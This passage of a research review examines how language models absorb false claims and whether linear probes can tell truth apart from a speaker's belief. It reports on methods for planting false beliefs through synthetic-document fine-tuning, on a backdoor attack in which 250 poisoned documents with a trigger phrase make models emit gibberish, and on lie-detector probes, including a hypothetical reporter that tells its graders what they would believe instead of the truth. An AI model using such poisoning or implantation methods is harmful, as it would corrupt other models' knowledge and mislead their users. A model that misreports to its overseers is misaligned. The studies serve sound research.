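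| One false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| By one digit (learnable) | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| By all the numbers (not learned) | 56.1 | 54.8 | – | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| No wrong answers in the text | 97.9 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

The right solution had an advantage only when the network could not predict the wrong answer. This held across a sevenfold range of network sizes, although most of the results above 474 million parameters come from only two runs each.

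The third row does not show that networks prefer a learnable falsehood to the truth. Counting only the right answer and the wrong answer that the digit selects, the network with 474 million parameters still gave the right answer 65.1% of the probability. Roughly a third of the total probability went to other wrong answers, which suggests that the network had only partly learned the digit rule. It may just have given the right answer less probability. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the networks may not have learned arithmetic equally well.

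The network's design also matters. On new problems, an older design with 413 million parameters chose the right solution only 51.2% of the time when errors were random, which is too close to 50% to count as a preference. All of these networks are far smaller than current commercial models and learned from computer-generated mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about larger systems.

### How frequency changes the result

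All the results so far, apart from those for entirely correct text, come from corpora with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. When a consistent false rule was more common than the correct one, the smallest networks followed the false rule.

| Correct solutions in the text | Solutions that follow the false rule | Pairs in which the false solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 60% | 72% |
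| 30% | 70% | 85% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% |

Each problem here has only one false solution, so counting pairs does not distort the result. The figures also do not show that networks exaggerate the majority, because a model that gave every false solution a probability of exactly 0.6 would prefer it in 100% of pairs.

Random errors had much less effect. In the 86-million-parameter network, four different random errors for every right solution reduced the right solution's share to 36.1%, still well above the 20% that a model following the frequencies would give it. The right solution therefore remained the most probable on many problems. A lie that four websites copy from one another would do more damage than four unrelated mistakes.

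### Implanting a false claim in a large model

A large model has already been trained on a great deal of text about most subjects, so a new falsehood usually contradicts what it has learned. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers as if a false claim were true. They then continue training another model on these documents, still by next-token prediction.

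In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one per training run, in the assistant model Llama 3.3 70B. Each run used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers define a model's belief in a claim as deeper the more the model uses the claim in related tasks, defends it when challenged and represents it internally like genuine knowledge.

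By the first two standards, most of the beliefs were deep. The baking model used 450 °F when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the false temperature affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Most beliefs also persisted when the models were told they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. When another model argued against the claims for four turns and pointed out contradictions, the trained models often defended them with details from the synthetic documents. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a second model, Qwen3-32B, which changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

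Telling a model in its prompt that a claim was true worked almost as well on related tasks as training it on the documents, but the prompted model often stopped asserting the claim under pressure. This difference suggests that the training did more than teach the model to act as if the claim were true.

The variety of the documents mattered. When Slocum and colleagues replaced them with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions, but it used the claim much less in tasks that depended on it indirectly. Beliefs usually began to appear with 2,000 to 10,000 documents. In several model families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models adopted the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, so these results give no sign that scale alone protects against consistent falsehoods.

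### Which claims resist

Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were the weakest. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability a model assigned to a false claim before training predicted fairly well how deeply the training would implant it.

Probes gave a similar result. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge, and it mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the correct versions as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. They then implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a stricter probe on both to find any direction that separated them. Tested on subjects it had not seen, this probe detected most of the false claims. It missed all of those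 about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before then.

A model may still believe an implanted claim that a probe picks out. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than normal web text does, and the stricter probe seems to have responded partly to how ordinary a statement was.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different internal measure, counting terms such as "false" and "mistaken" after translating activations from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words. In models trained on synthetic documents about one false claim, these terms still appeared when the text stated a different falsehood but were rare when it stated the claim from training. The training changed how the models treated that claim but not their general response to falsehoods,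 as one would expect if that response depends on comparing statements with memory.

The same kind of training sometimes did damage beyond the one claim, weakening the models' ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist.

A low count of falsity terms need not mean that a belief is stored in the weights. Sutradhar and Roger trained another model to accept whatever a special tag in its prompt contained, and it then used few falsity terms for tagged claims it had never trained on. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the more general concern that an implanted belief may be role-play or may hold only in some contexts. The gravity example shows such dependence on context. Slocum and colleagues found evidence against role-play. When asked to examine its own reasoning, a model told to pretend a claim was true gave it up much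 more readily than a model trained on documents did.

### Documents labelled false

If models weighed text by its source, a warning at the top of a document should reduce its effect. Slocum and colleagues opened every synthetic document with a one-sentence warning that it was artificial and meant to give language models a false belief. In another version, they added a summary of the story that identified the false parts. Both warnings reduced belief in the most blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When the researchers asked the models directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models detected the warning and easily identified the documents as false.

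The source's apparent reputation also mattered little. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and the models adopted the claims equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some beliefs, but it also made the documents more generic. The researchers did not attribute the claims to real sources with a poor reputation, which would have tested the effect of reputation more directly.

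These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which models learned more from a reliable tag or a formal style, but the training differed. In the alias experiment, discounting the unreliable definitions helped the model predict other training text. Here, the synthetic documents all agreed with one another, and heeding the warning did not help the model predict any other document in the fine-tuning data. Learning the story helped it predict the next 40,000 documents whether or not a warning came first. After that many documents, the beliefs may also have been too strong for a modest effect of credibility to show.

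One kind of label did work when the researchers trained models on chats instead of documents. An instruction called the claims false and told the model to pretend they were true, and when the researchers later removed it, the models no longer showed the belief. With documents, the same approach worked only partly. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role, which left its normal answers unchanged. This fits the speaker claim, since the model would be storing the falsehood as something a particular speaker says. The instruction also contained the whole false story, so a simpler possible explanation is that the model could predict the chats by copying from it and had less to memorise. But the longer warning also summarised the story and did not protect the model, so copying is probably not the whole explanation.

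These experiments are evidence against a strong version of the reliability claim, that a model automatically discounts text it could identify as untrustworthy. They involved assistants and intensive training on one subject, so they do not show how a base model treats the occasional fact-check or retraction notice among billions of ordinary documents.

### Repeating a falsehood and acting on it

A model can also repeat a false statement almost every time yet rarely use it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. They then tested the models with a game in which a fixed program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" For comparison,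 they trained the same models on true statements in the same format. The table gives results for four of the models in percent.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | False capital picked in the game, after true training | False capital picked, after false training | Right capital picked, after true training | Right capital picked, after false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
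| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (base model) | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

After false training, all eight models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests, but the share of games that ended with that capital rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game partly understates the effect, because the program can correct a single wrong answer. But even on individual questions that distinguished the two capitals, the smallest model's answers favoured the false one only 42.4% of the time.

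The larger models had evidently kept the true capital and could still use it when the question took a different form. Training on many copies of one false sentence seems to change how a model completes that sentence, but not much else. Slocum and colleagues' result with paraphrases supports this, and suggests that a false claim does more harm when its wording varies than when it is repeated word for word.

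Tian and Rizoiu also used a real case from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action over fires of any kind, and 24 of them were charged with lighting fires deliberately. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Most of the prompts that produced the claim did not mention arson.

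The models often left out the false number but still repeated the story. In a further test, misleading wording about arrests led models to assert that the arrests had happened even when the training text gave the correct figure of 24. The samples are small, and the three runs with the false posts varied from 2 to 8 assertions in 12 answers. Still, the results suggest that a test of whether a model has learned a falsehood should check more than the number or name that a fact-checker would correct.

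### Why 250 documents can be enough for an attack

Much smaller amounts of text can change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and hid a fixed number of malicious documents in the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

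The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of documents mattered, rather than their percentage, when they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that behaviour.

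This result doesn't show that 250 web pages can make any model believe a falsehood. The planted behaviour is producing gibberish, which makes no claim about the world that a model could believe. It also depends on a trigger phrase, whereas a belief should affect answers to many questions that don't contain that phrase.

The poisoned documents also had little competition. A rare trigger phrase hardly occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to show the model what normally follows it. A false claim about Paris, however, competes with every accurate document about the city, and a larger collection has more of them. The trigger phrase's lack of competition probably explains why the number of documents needed stayed constant. It also suggests that a similar number might suffice for a false claim about a subject few others have written about, though Souly and colleagues did not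 test this.

### What conflict leaves in place

Mistyped dates and arithmetic slips resemble Krestnikov's random errors. They vary so much that no single error is as common as the right answer, so a model can discard them without judging which sources are reliable. Common misconceptions resemble his false rule, because the people who hold them give the same answer. When that answer is more frequent than the correct one, next-token prediction favours it, as it did when the largest GPT-3 model answered that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

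A large store of other knowledge gives a model some protection against false claims, which is why the inverse cube law was hard to implant. But this protection comes from the earlier text whether or not that text is true, so a model trained on medical writing from the 1970s would probably also resist the first papers that blamed stomach ulcers on a bacterium. To accept them, it would have to give the new evidence more weight than its share of the documents.

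## Tests that separate truth from what a speaker believes

A model that resists a false claim contradicting its earlier training text may represent the claim as false, or only as something few writers would say. Researchers can rarely tell which from ordinary text, because true statements are usually also widely believed and likely to be written.

An experimenter needs statements that have some of these properties but not others to tell them apart. The table compares a quantity that tracks whether a statement is true with one that tracks whether the supposed speaker would agree with it.

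| Statement | Supposed speaker | Quantity that tracks truth | Quantity that tracks the speaker's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Earth orbits the Sun" | Modern astronomer | High | High |
| "The Earth orbits the Sun" | Medieval astronomer | High | Low |
| "The Sun orbits the Earth" | Medieval astronomer | Low | High |
| "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" | Home-remedies forum | Low | High |
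| "A bacterium causes many stomach ulcers" | Physicians before the 1980s | High, if the training text holds enough evidence | Low |

The first row is the usual case and distinguishes nothing. The last row is the hardest to set up because it needs a model trained on text that contains evidence for a fact the authorities in that text deny.

### Probes trained on labelled statements

Most tests use linear probes. If *h* is the list of a model's activations at some point in a text, the probe calculates

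*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to statements labelled true or false, then test the probe on other statements. If it succeeds, *w* gives a truth direction.

Azaria and Mitchell reported early results of this kind in 2023, using statements about subjects such as scientific facts and chemical elements. Later that year, Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements about where cities are and what Spanish words mean. They also tested whether such a probe might only be detecting probable text. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues explain in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) that a model often assigns much higher probability to true statements than to false ones, so a probe that detects probability can be mistaken for one that detects truth.

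Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that probes of Azaria and Mitchell's kind also failed on negated statements. A probe that detects whether Paris and France belong together will separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain", but it will also give a high score to "Paris is not in France".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained such failures by distinguishing two directions in the activations. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from a constant, a probe's score is then roughly

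*a*τ + *c*τ*s*.

The number *a* measures how much the probe relies on a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements, and *c* measures how much it relies on one that reverses under negation. On affirmative statements the score is (*a* + *c*)τ, so training on those alone cannot separate *a* from *c*. On negated statements the score is (*a* − *c*)τ, which has the wrong sign whenever *c* is larger than *a*. Training on both kinds of statement favours a probe with a small *c*.

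All these probes require researchers to supply labels for what is true. A successful probe shows that a linear combination of the model's activations matches those labels. Because the labels were used to select this combination from many possible ones, the match does not show that next-token prediction gave it any special role.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction from logical consistency alone in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations on both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", because a probe could otherwise separate the two groups by the last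 word.

A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". The method adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. If *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

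Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the method cannot determine which side of its direction means "true". Estimates based on agreement between sources have the same limitation. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever reading was more accurate, which requires labels. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the "true" side without labels, but this would require independent evidence of what "and" means.

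"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five of the models, leaving out one that had trained on most of the sets, its method for finding true answers in a model's activations without labels was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. For GPT-J, a base model, the three figures were 61.7%, 56.0% and 78.1%. Several of the question sets asked whether a review was positive or what a text was about, so they hardly tested the difference between truth and common belief.

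A more relevant experiment placed questions with wrong answers before the real question. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this case, whatever the probe had found did not follow the model's output. However, the result comes from a single model, which had been trained specifically on question answering.

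### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't favor truth over other yes-or-no properties. For any such property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "k", let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* makes the first term of the loss [*h* − *h*]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. In the "k" example, the probe reaches the lowest possible loss while answering "Yes" to every question that contains the letter.

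A second theorem shows that, with a symmetrical version of the formula, any probe can be changed to give an arbitrary set of answers without changing its loss. Neither theorem shows that a linear probe could express such answers, or that training would find them. That depends on which features stand out in the activations, which Farquhar and colleagues studied experimentally.

In one experiment, researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Unsupervised methods applied to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, then classified the reviews no better than chance. Many of the probes instead perfectly separated the prompts containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed".

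In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The methods found Alice's opinion instead of the actual tone of the review. But the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so her opinion was also the probable next word. Farquhar and colleagues mention an even simpler explanation, that the probe detected whether the final word, "positive" or "negative", matched the one in Alice's opinion.

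A third experiment avoids that explanation by never stating Alice's opinion on the text in question. In the prompt's earlier examples, she classified texts correctly, except that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The search method ran many times from different random starting points. Almost half of the resulting probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, but they did well on other texts. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answers.

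These experiments count against the search method, because it cannot identify which of several consistent features is the truth. They do not show that Chinchilla failed to represent the correct answer. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations from the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, they saw groups for her opinion and, within these, smaller groups for the tone of the review.

They also found that contrast-consistent search usually agreed with a method that ignores consistency and picks the direction in which the activations vary most. Consistency therefore seems to have contributed little to the original results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly describes the method as assuming that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, which may not be true.

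### Can more consistency help?

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency can never guarantee that a method has found truth. A person with a coherent but mistaken set of beliefs also accepts a statement exactly when they reject its negation. Farquhar and colleagues expect further logical rules to have the same weakness, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs are often fairly consistent.

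Wen and colleagues (2025) use a broader kind of consistency called mutual predictability. Their method searches for a set of answers in which a model can predict each answer from the others. This should help against scattered errors, since one random arithmetic slip doesn't help predict another. It should help much less against a flat-earther's errors, because his answers about horizons, satellites and time zones predict one another well. Krestnikov's networks showed the same contrast between random and coherent errors in training.

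Mutual predictability may still favour the truth in practice if true answers fit together across more subjects than any false set of beliefs does. A test on arithmetic or everyday facts cannot show that this holds for disputed subjects, where a coherent false alternative exists.

### What a human judge would believe

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a related problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. In their scenario, a model holds information that people lack. Developers train a reporter, a component that reads the model's activations and answers questions, and reward it according to their own judgements.

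One reporter could give the answer that the model represents as true, while another could predict what a human would believe. Both would do equally well on every question the developers can judge correctly, but the second would get a higher reward where the developers are mistaken. For example, a model trained on medical text from the 1970s might have combined scattered observations of bacteria in stomach samples into the right explanation of ulcers, but physicians who graded its reporter would probably have marked that explanation wrong.

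The second reporter is a case of perspective-modelling, with the human judge as the speaker. More labels of the same kind do not remove this reporter. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) notes that the main difficulty is finding patterns that still hold on questions whose answers people cannot check.

### Alice answers correctly and Bob doesn't

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions. The training text contained the correct answer when the prompt included the name "Alice" and a systematic mistake when it included "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only when its first digit is one too high.

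The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and applied them to prompts with Bob's. Because Alice is always right, a probe for the correct answer and a probe for what the model is about to write look the same during training, but they differ on Bob's prompts.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it scored 0.79. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the transferred probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

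Probes on the middle layers usually kept giving the correct answer, but some on later layers switched to Bob's. This pattern is plausible if the network first computes several things about the question and then determines what to write. A researcher who probes the wrong layer may mistake the speaker's answer for the truth.

Contrast-consistent search transferred less well, recovering 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. When Mallen and colleagues also trained it on Bob's questions, as its inventors intended, it recovered only 15%, so being able to use unlabelled data was a disadvantage here. In Mistral 7B, more varied wording in the prompts reduced the share of the gap it recovered from 67% to zero, while the result for the best probe trained on labelled data barely changed.

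These results show that a probe trained on truthful text can find something other than what the model is about to write. They don't show that it has found the truth, because the correct answers are also Alice's answers. A network might store what Alice would say and keep this available when it writes as Bob. This is a serious possibility because probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts did not switch to the correct output in Alice's prompts either. The networks may have held two sets of answers, much as the arithmetic networks of Joshi and colleagues did for their speakers.

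The researchers also used the probes to detect when the model was writing untruthfully. They recorded the normal pattern of probe scores across layers for Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. This method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It worked almost perfectly where the two characters' answers clearly differed and less well where they did not, which suggests that the detector was responding to more than the character's name.

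### Strong moves behind weak play

In chess, an experimenter can check whether a move is good without relying on players' opinions. Karvonen's experiment left open whether a network represents a move as good while predicting that a weak player will miss it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Playing Dumb*, using Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human moves.

Maia-2 receives the board position and both players' rating bands, so it doesn't have to infer who is playing. The study therefore doesn't test the speaker claim. The study's advantage is that the researchers could change only the stated rating while keeping the position and the network fixed. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicted a serious mistake at low ratings and the move a chess engine judged best at high ratings.

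They first trained linear probes for 172 facts about the position, such as whether a particular piece was under threat. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly varied with the stated rating. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. Maia-2 evidently still encoded threats internally when it predicted that a novice would overlook them.

The researchers then changed how the network used this information. In one experiment, they strengthened internal features associated with the relevant fact. In another, they retrained only the final layer, which converts activations into moves. The table shows the percentage of the time that the network's first choice was the best move.

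| Stated rating | Unaltered | Random features strengthened | Relevant features strengthened | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

A final layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still found the best move 80.0% of the time when given activations from the lowest rating band. The activations for a weak player therefore contained nearly all the information needed to choose the best move, in much the same form as those for a strong player.

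This differs somewhat from computing a stronger move and then not predicting it. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each of 71 facts, using the best moves as labels. From the second-lowest band upwards, these layers did worse on average than the unaltered network in positions that depended on a different fact. If Maia-2 already represented the best move in some general way, a layer trained on threats to the queen should have helped more in other positions. The retrained layers may have learned to work out a move from facts that the network represents but does not use when it predicts a novice's move.

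The probes for facts about the board are the clearest case so far of a quantity that agrees with an external standard and stays the same when the speaker changes. But Maia-2 gets the whole board as input, while a language model has to learn facts about subjects such as vaccines from unreliable reports.

By construction, Maia-2 already predicted that highly rated players would play every one of the best moves, so the retrained layer could have recovered what a strong player would do, which is again one speaker's view. Positions where Maia-2 predicts a mistake at every rating would be a better test, because the engine's move would differ from the move predicted for any player.

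### Flat-earthers, alchemy and square brackets

To compare a speaker's beliefs with the facts in language, Von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Each character received about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs are false. Three assistant models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answered every question once in character and once as a helpful assistant.

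In the first version of the data, every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true answer follows the assistant's, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. Several earlier studies have the same flaw. To remove it, the researchers made a second version in which both answers follow the character's prompt. The flat-earther's prompt, for example, now precedes a statement that the Earth is a globe, as in the second row of the table of astronomers.

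They also tested three other properties that a probe might confuse with truth. The likelihood test used a prompt with a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers and examples that followed the rule, which made a wrong answer more probable than the right one. The test of a character's belief used a prompt stating that someone called Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. The test of obedience to instructions asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the model's reply was either "(13)", the correct sum in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", a wrong sum in the correct brackets.

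The table gives AUROC scores for linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The probes differ mainly in the text they were trained on.

| Training text of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, outside a chat | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts, as replies in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
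| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, plus false answers given on instruction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first column of scores can be misleading. Two probes that seemed good at detecting falsehoods there did worse than chance in the second column, where both answers followed the same prompt. The probes in the first two rows were trained on data from Marks and Tegmark and from Bürger and colleagues, including negated statements. They distinguished truth from likelihood almost perfectly, but scored wrong answers that followed instructions above right answers that didn't. Evidently, training a probe to avoid one confound does little to protect it from another.

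The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data added questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that truth no longer coincided with obedience or high probability. As the researchers point out, this makes its perfect scores on those two tests unsurprising. Its success with the 15 characters is better evidence, because it had trained only on cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. It scored at least 0.90 on all three models with both versions of the characters' data. It scored lowest on the fictional characters, where the prompt suggests a world with different facts.

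Probes could still read the true answer from the model's activations while it played a character who would deny that answer, so the activations contain more than the current character's opinion. But von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly by default, and they describe the target of their probes as the assistant's default belief. Probes that detected what the assistant would say, whichever character was speaking, would score the same as probes that detected truth. Distinguishing the two would require questions that the assistant gets wrong even though its training text contains what it needs to answer them correctly.

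In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. None of the three properties can explain that failure, which suggests that other confounds remain.

### When a truth direction reverses

The characters' prompts were short, and each conversation had only one question. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied conversations with several exchanges, mainly in the assistant model Gemma 3 27B.

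Researchers fitted a probe to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few examples, the probe's scores reversed, so that it classified false answers as true. The probe had apparently learned to detect something like the appropriate answer in context, which is normally the true answer.

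The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training data, so that it had to find a direction that held up with and without the instruction. They replayed two conversations to the model, one about its own consciousness and one in which it gradually takes on the role of a spiritual being and talks about chakras. To measure the effect, they added up the following difference over all questions:

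score of the true answer − score of the false answer.

The total stayed positive throughout for general questions but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95% in both conversations, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%.

Whether a model has conscious experiences is disputed, so the consciousness results depend on which answer the researchers treated as true. This objection applies less to the chakra conversation. However, Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and Qwen3 14B answered the harder questions too unreliably for this part of the study to be repeated with it.

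Further experiments suggest that the scores change because the model is playing a role. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The scores hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the model had supposedly written at a user's request. The story contained many false statements, but the model was presenting them as fiction rather than speaking as someone who believed them. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so larger models are not necessarily more stable.

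Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search. It usually did better than chance when there was no preceding conversation, but worse than chance on questions about the subject of a long conversation. In some conversations, it was unreliable even on general questions.

These reversals show that the fitted direction follows the speaker's view on some subjects, even if it appears to track truth on others. The model might still represent the truth along another direction. The probe of von Klinski and colleagues may use such a direction, because it kept separating true from false answers when the model played a flat-earther. Both groups trained their probes on deliberately inverted answers, but they read the activations at different tokens and used different subjects and prompts, so it is unclear why only one probe kept working. Von Klinski and colleagues leave longer conversations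 for future work.

Both studies used assistants, which play a default character unless asked to play another. A direction that stays stable when the speaker changes might therefore represent that character's opinion rather than the truth. A base model has no default character, so a probe that kept working across speakers there would be more direct evidence about next-token prediction. Mallen and colleagues come closest with their fine-tuned base models, but the fine-tuning itself taught those models that one of the two speakers is always right.

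## Training data that marks who said what

Probing experiments look for a distinction between truth and opinion that training may have produced. Developers could instead build part of that distinction into the training data. The simplest way is to label each document with its source and still train the model to predict the next token. A more radical proposal is to turn most documents into records that someone made a claim, and train the model to estimate whether the claim is true.

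### Useful biographies among junk

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how a source label affects what a network stores. They trained networks from scratch on short biographies of invented people, which included facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They calculated the minimum number of bits a network must have stored from how accurately it reproduced these facts. Networks stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

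The researchers then cut these useful biographies to an eighth of the training text. The rest was junk, usually biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for a network to learn facts about them. In some runs, every useful biography began with a special token as a source label. The table compares the useful knowledge stored with the amount stored after 100 appearances without junk.

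| Junk in the training text | Label on useful biographies | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored (approximate %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 100 |
| Rarely repeated people | No | 100 | 5 |
| Rarely repeated people | No | 300 | 33 |
| Rarely repeated people | No | 600 | 67 |
| Rarely repeated people | No | 1,000 | 77 |
| Rarely repeated people | Yes | 100 | 50 |
| Rarely repeated people | Yes | 300 | 100 |
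| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | No | 100 | 100 |

Junk text in the training data reduced the knowledge a model stored by a factor of up to 20. Putting a single token in front of the useful text limited the reduction to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. They conclude that a model can identify knowledge-rich websites on its own and learn more from them.

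The useful and junk biographies, however, were equally accurate about their invented subjects and differed only in how often their facts were repeated. By this standard, a conspiracy website that repeats the same stories would count as useful, and a careful archive that mentions each of a million townspeople once would count as junk. The experiment shows that a label can help a network memorise repeated facts, but not that it can help the network learn which sources are accurate.

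### Web addresses in pretraining

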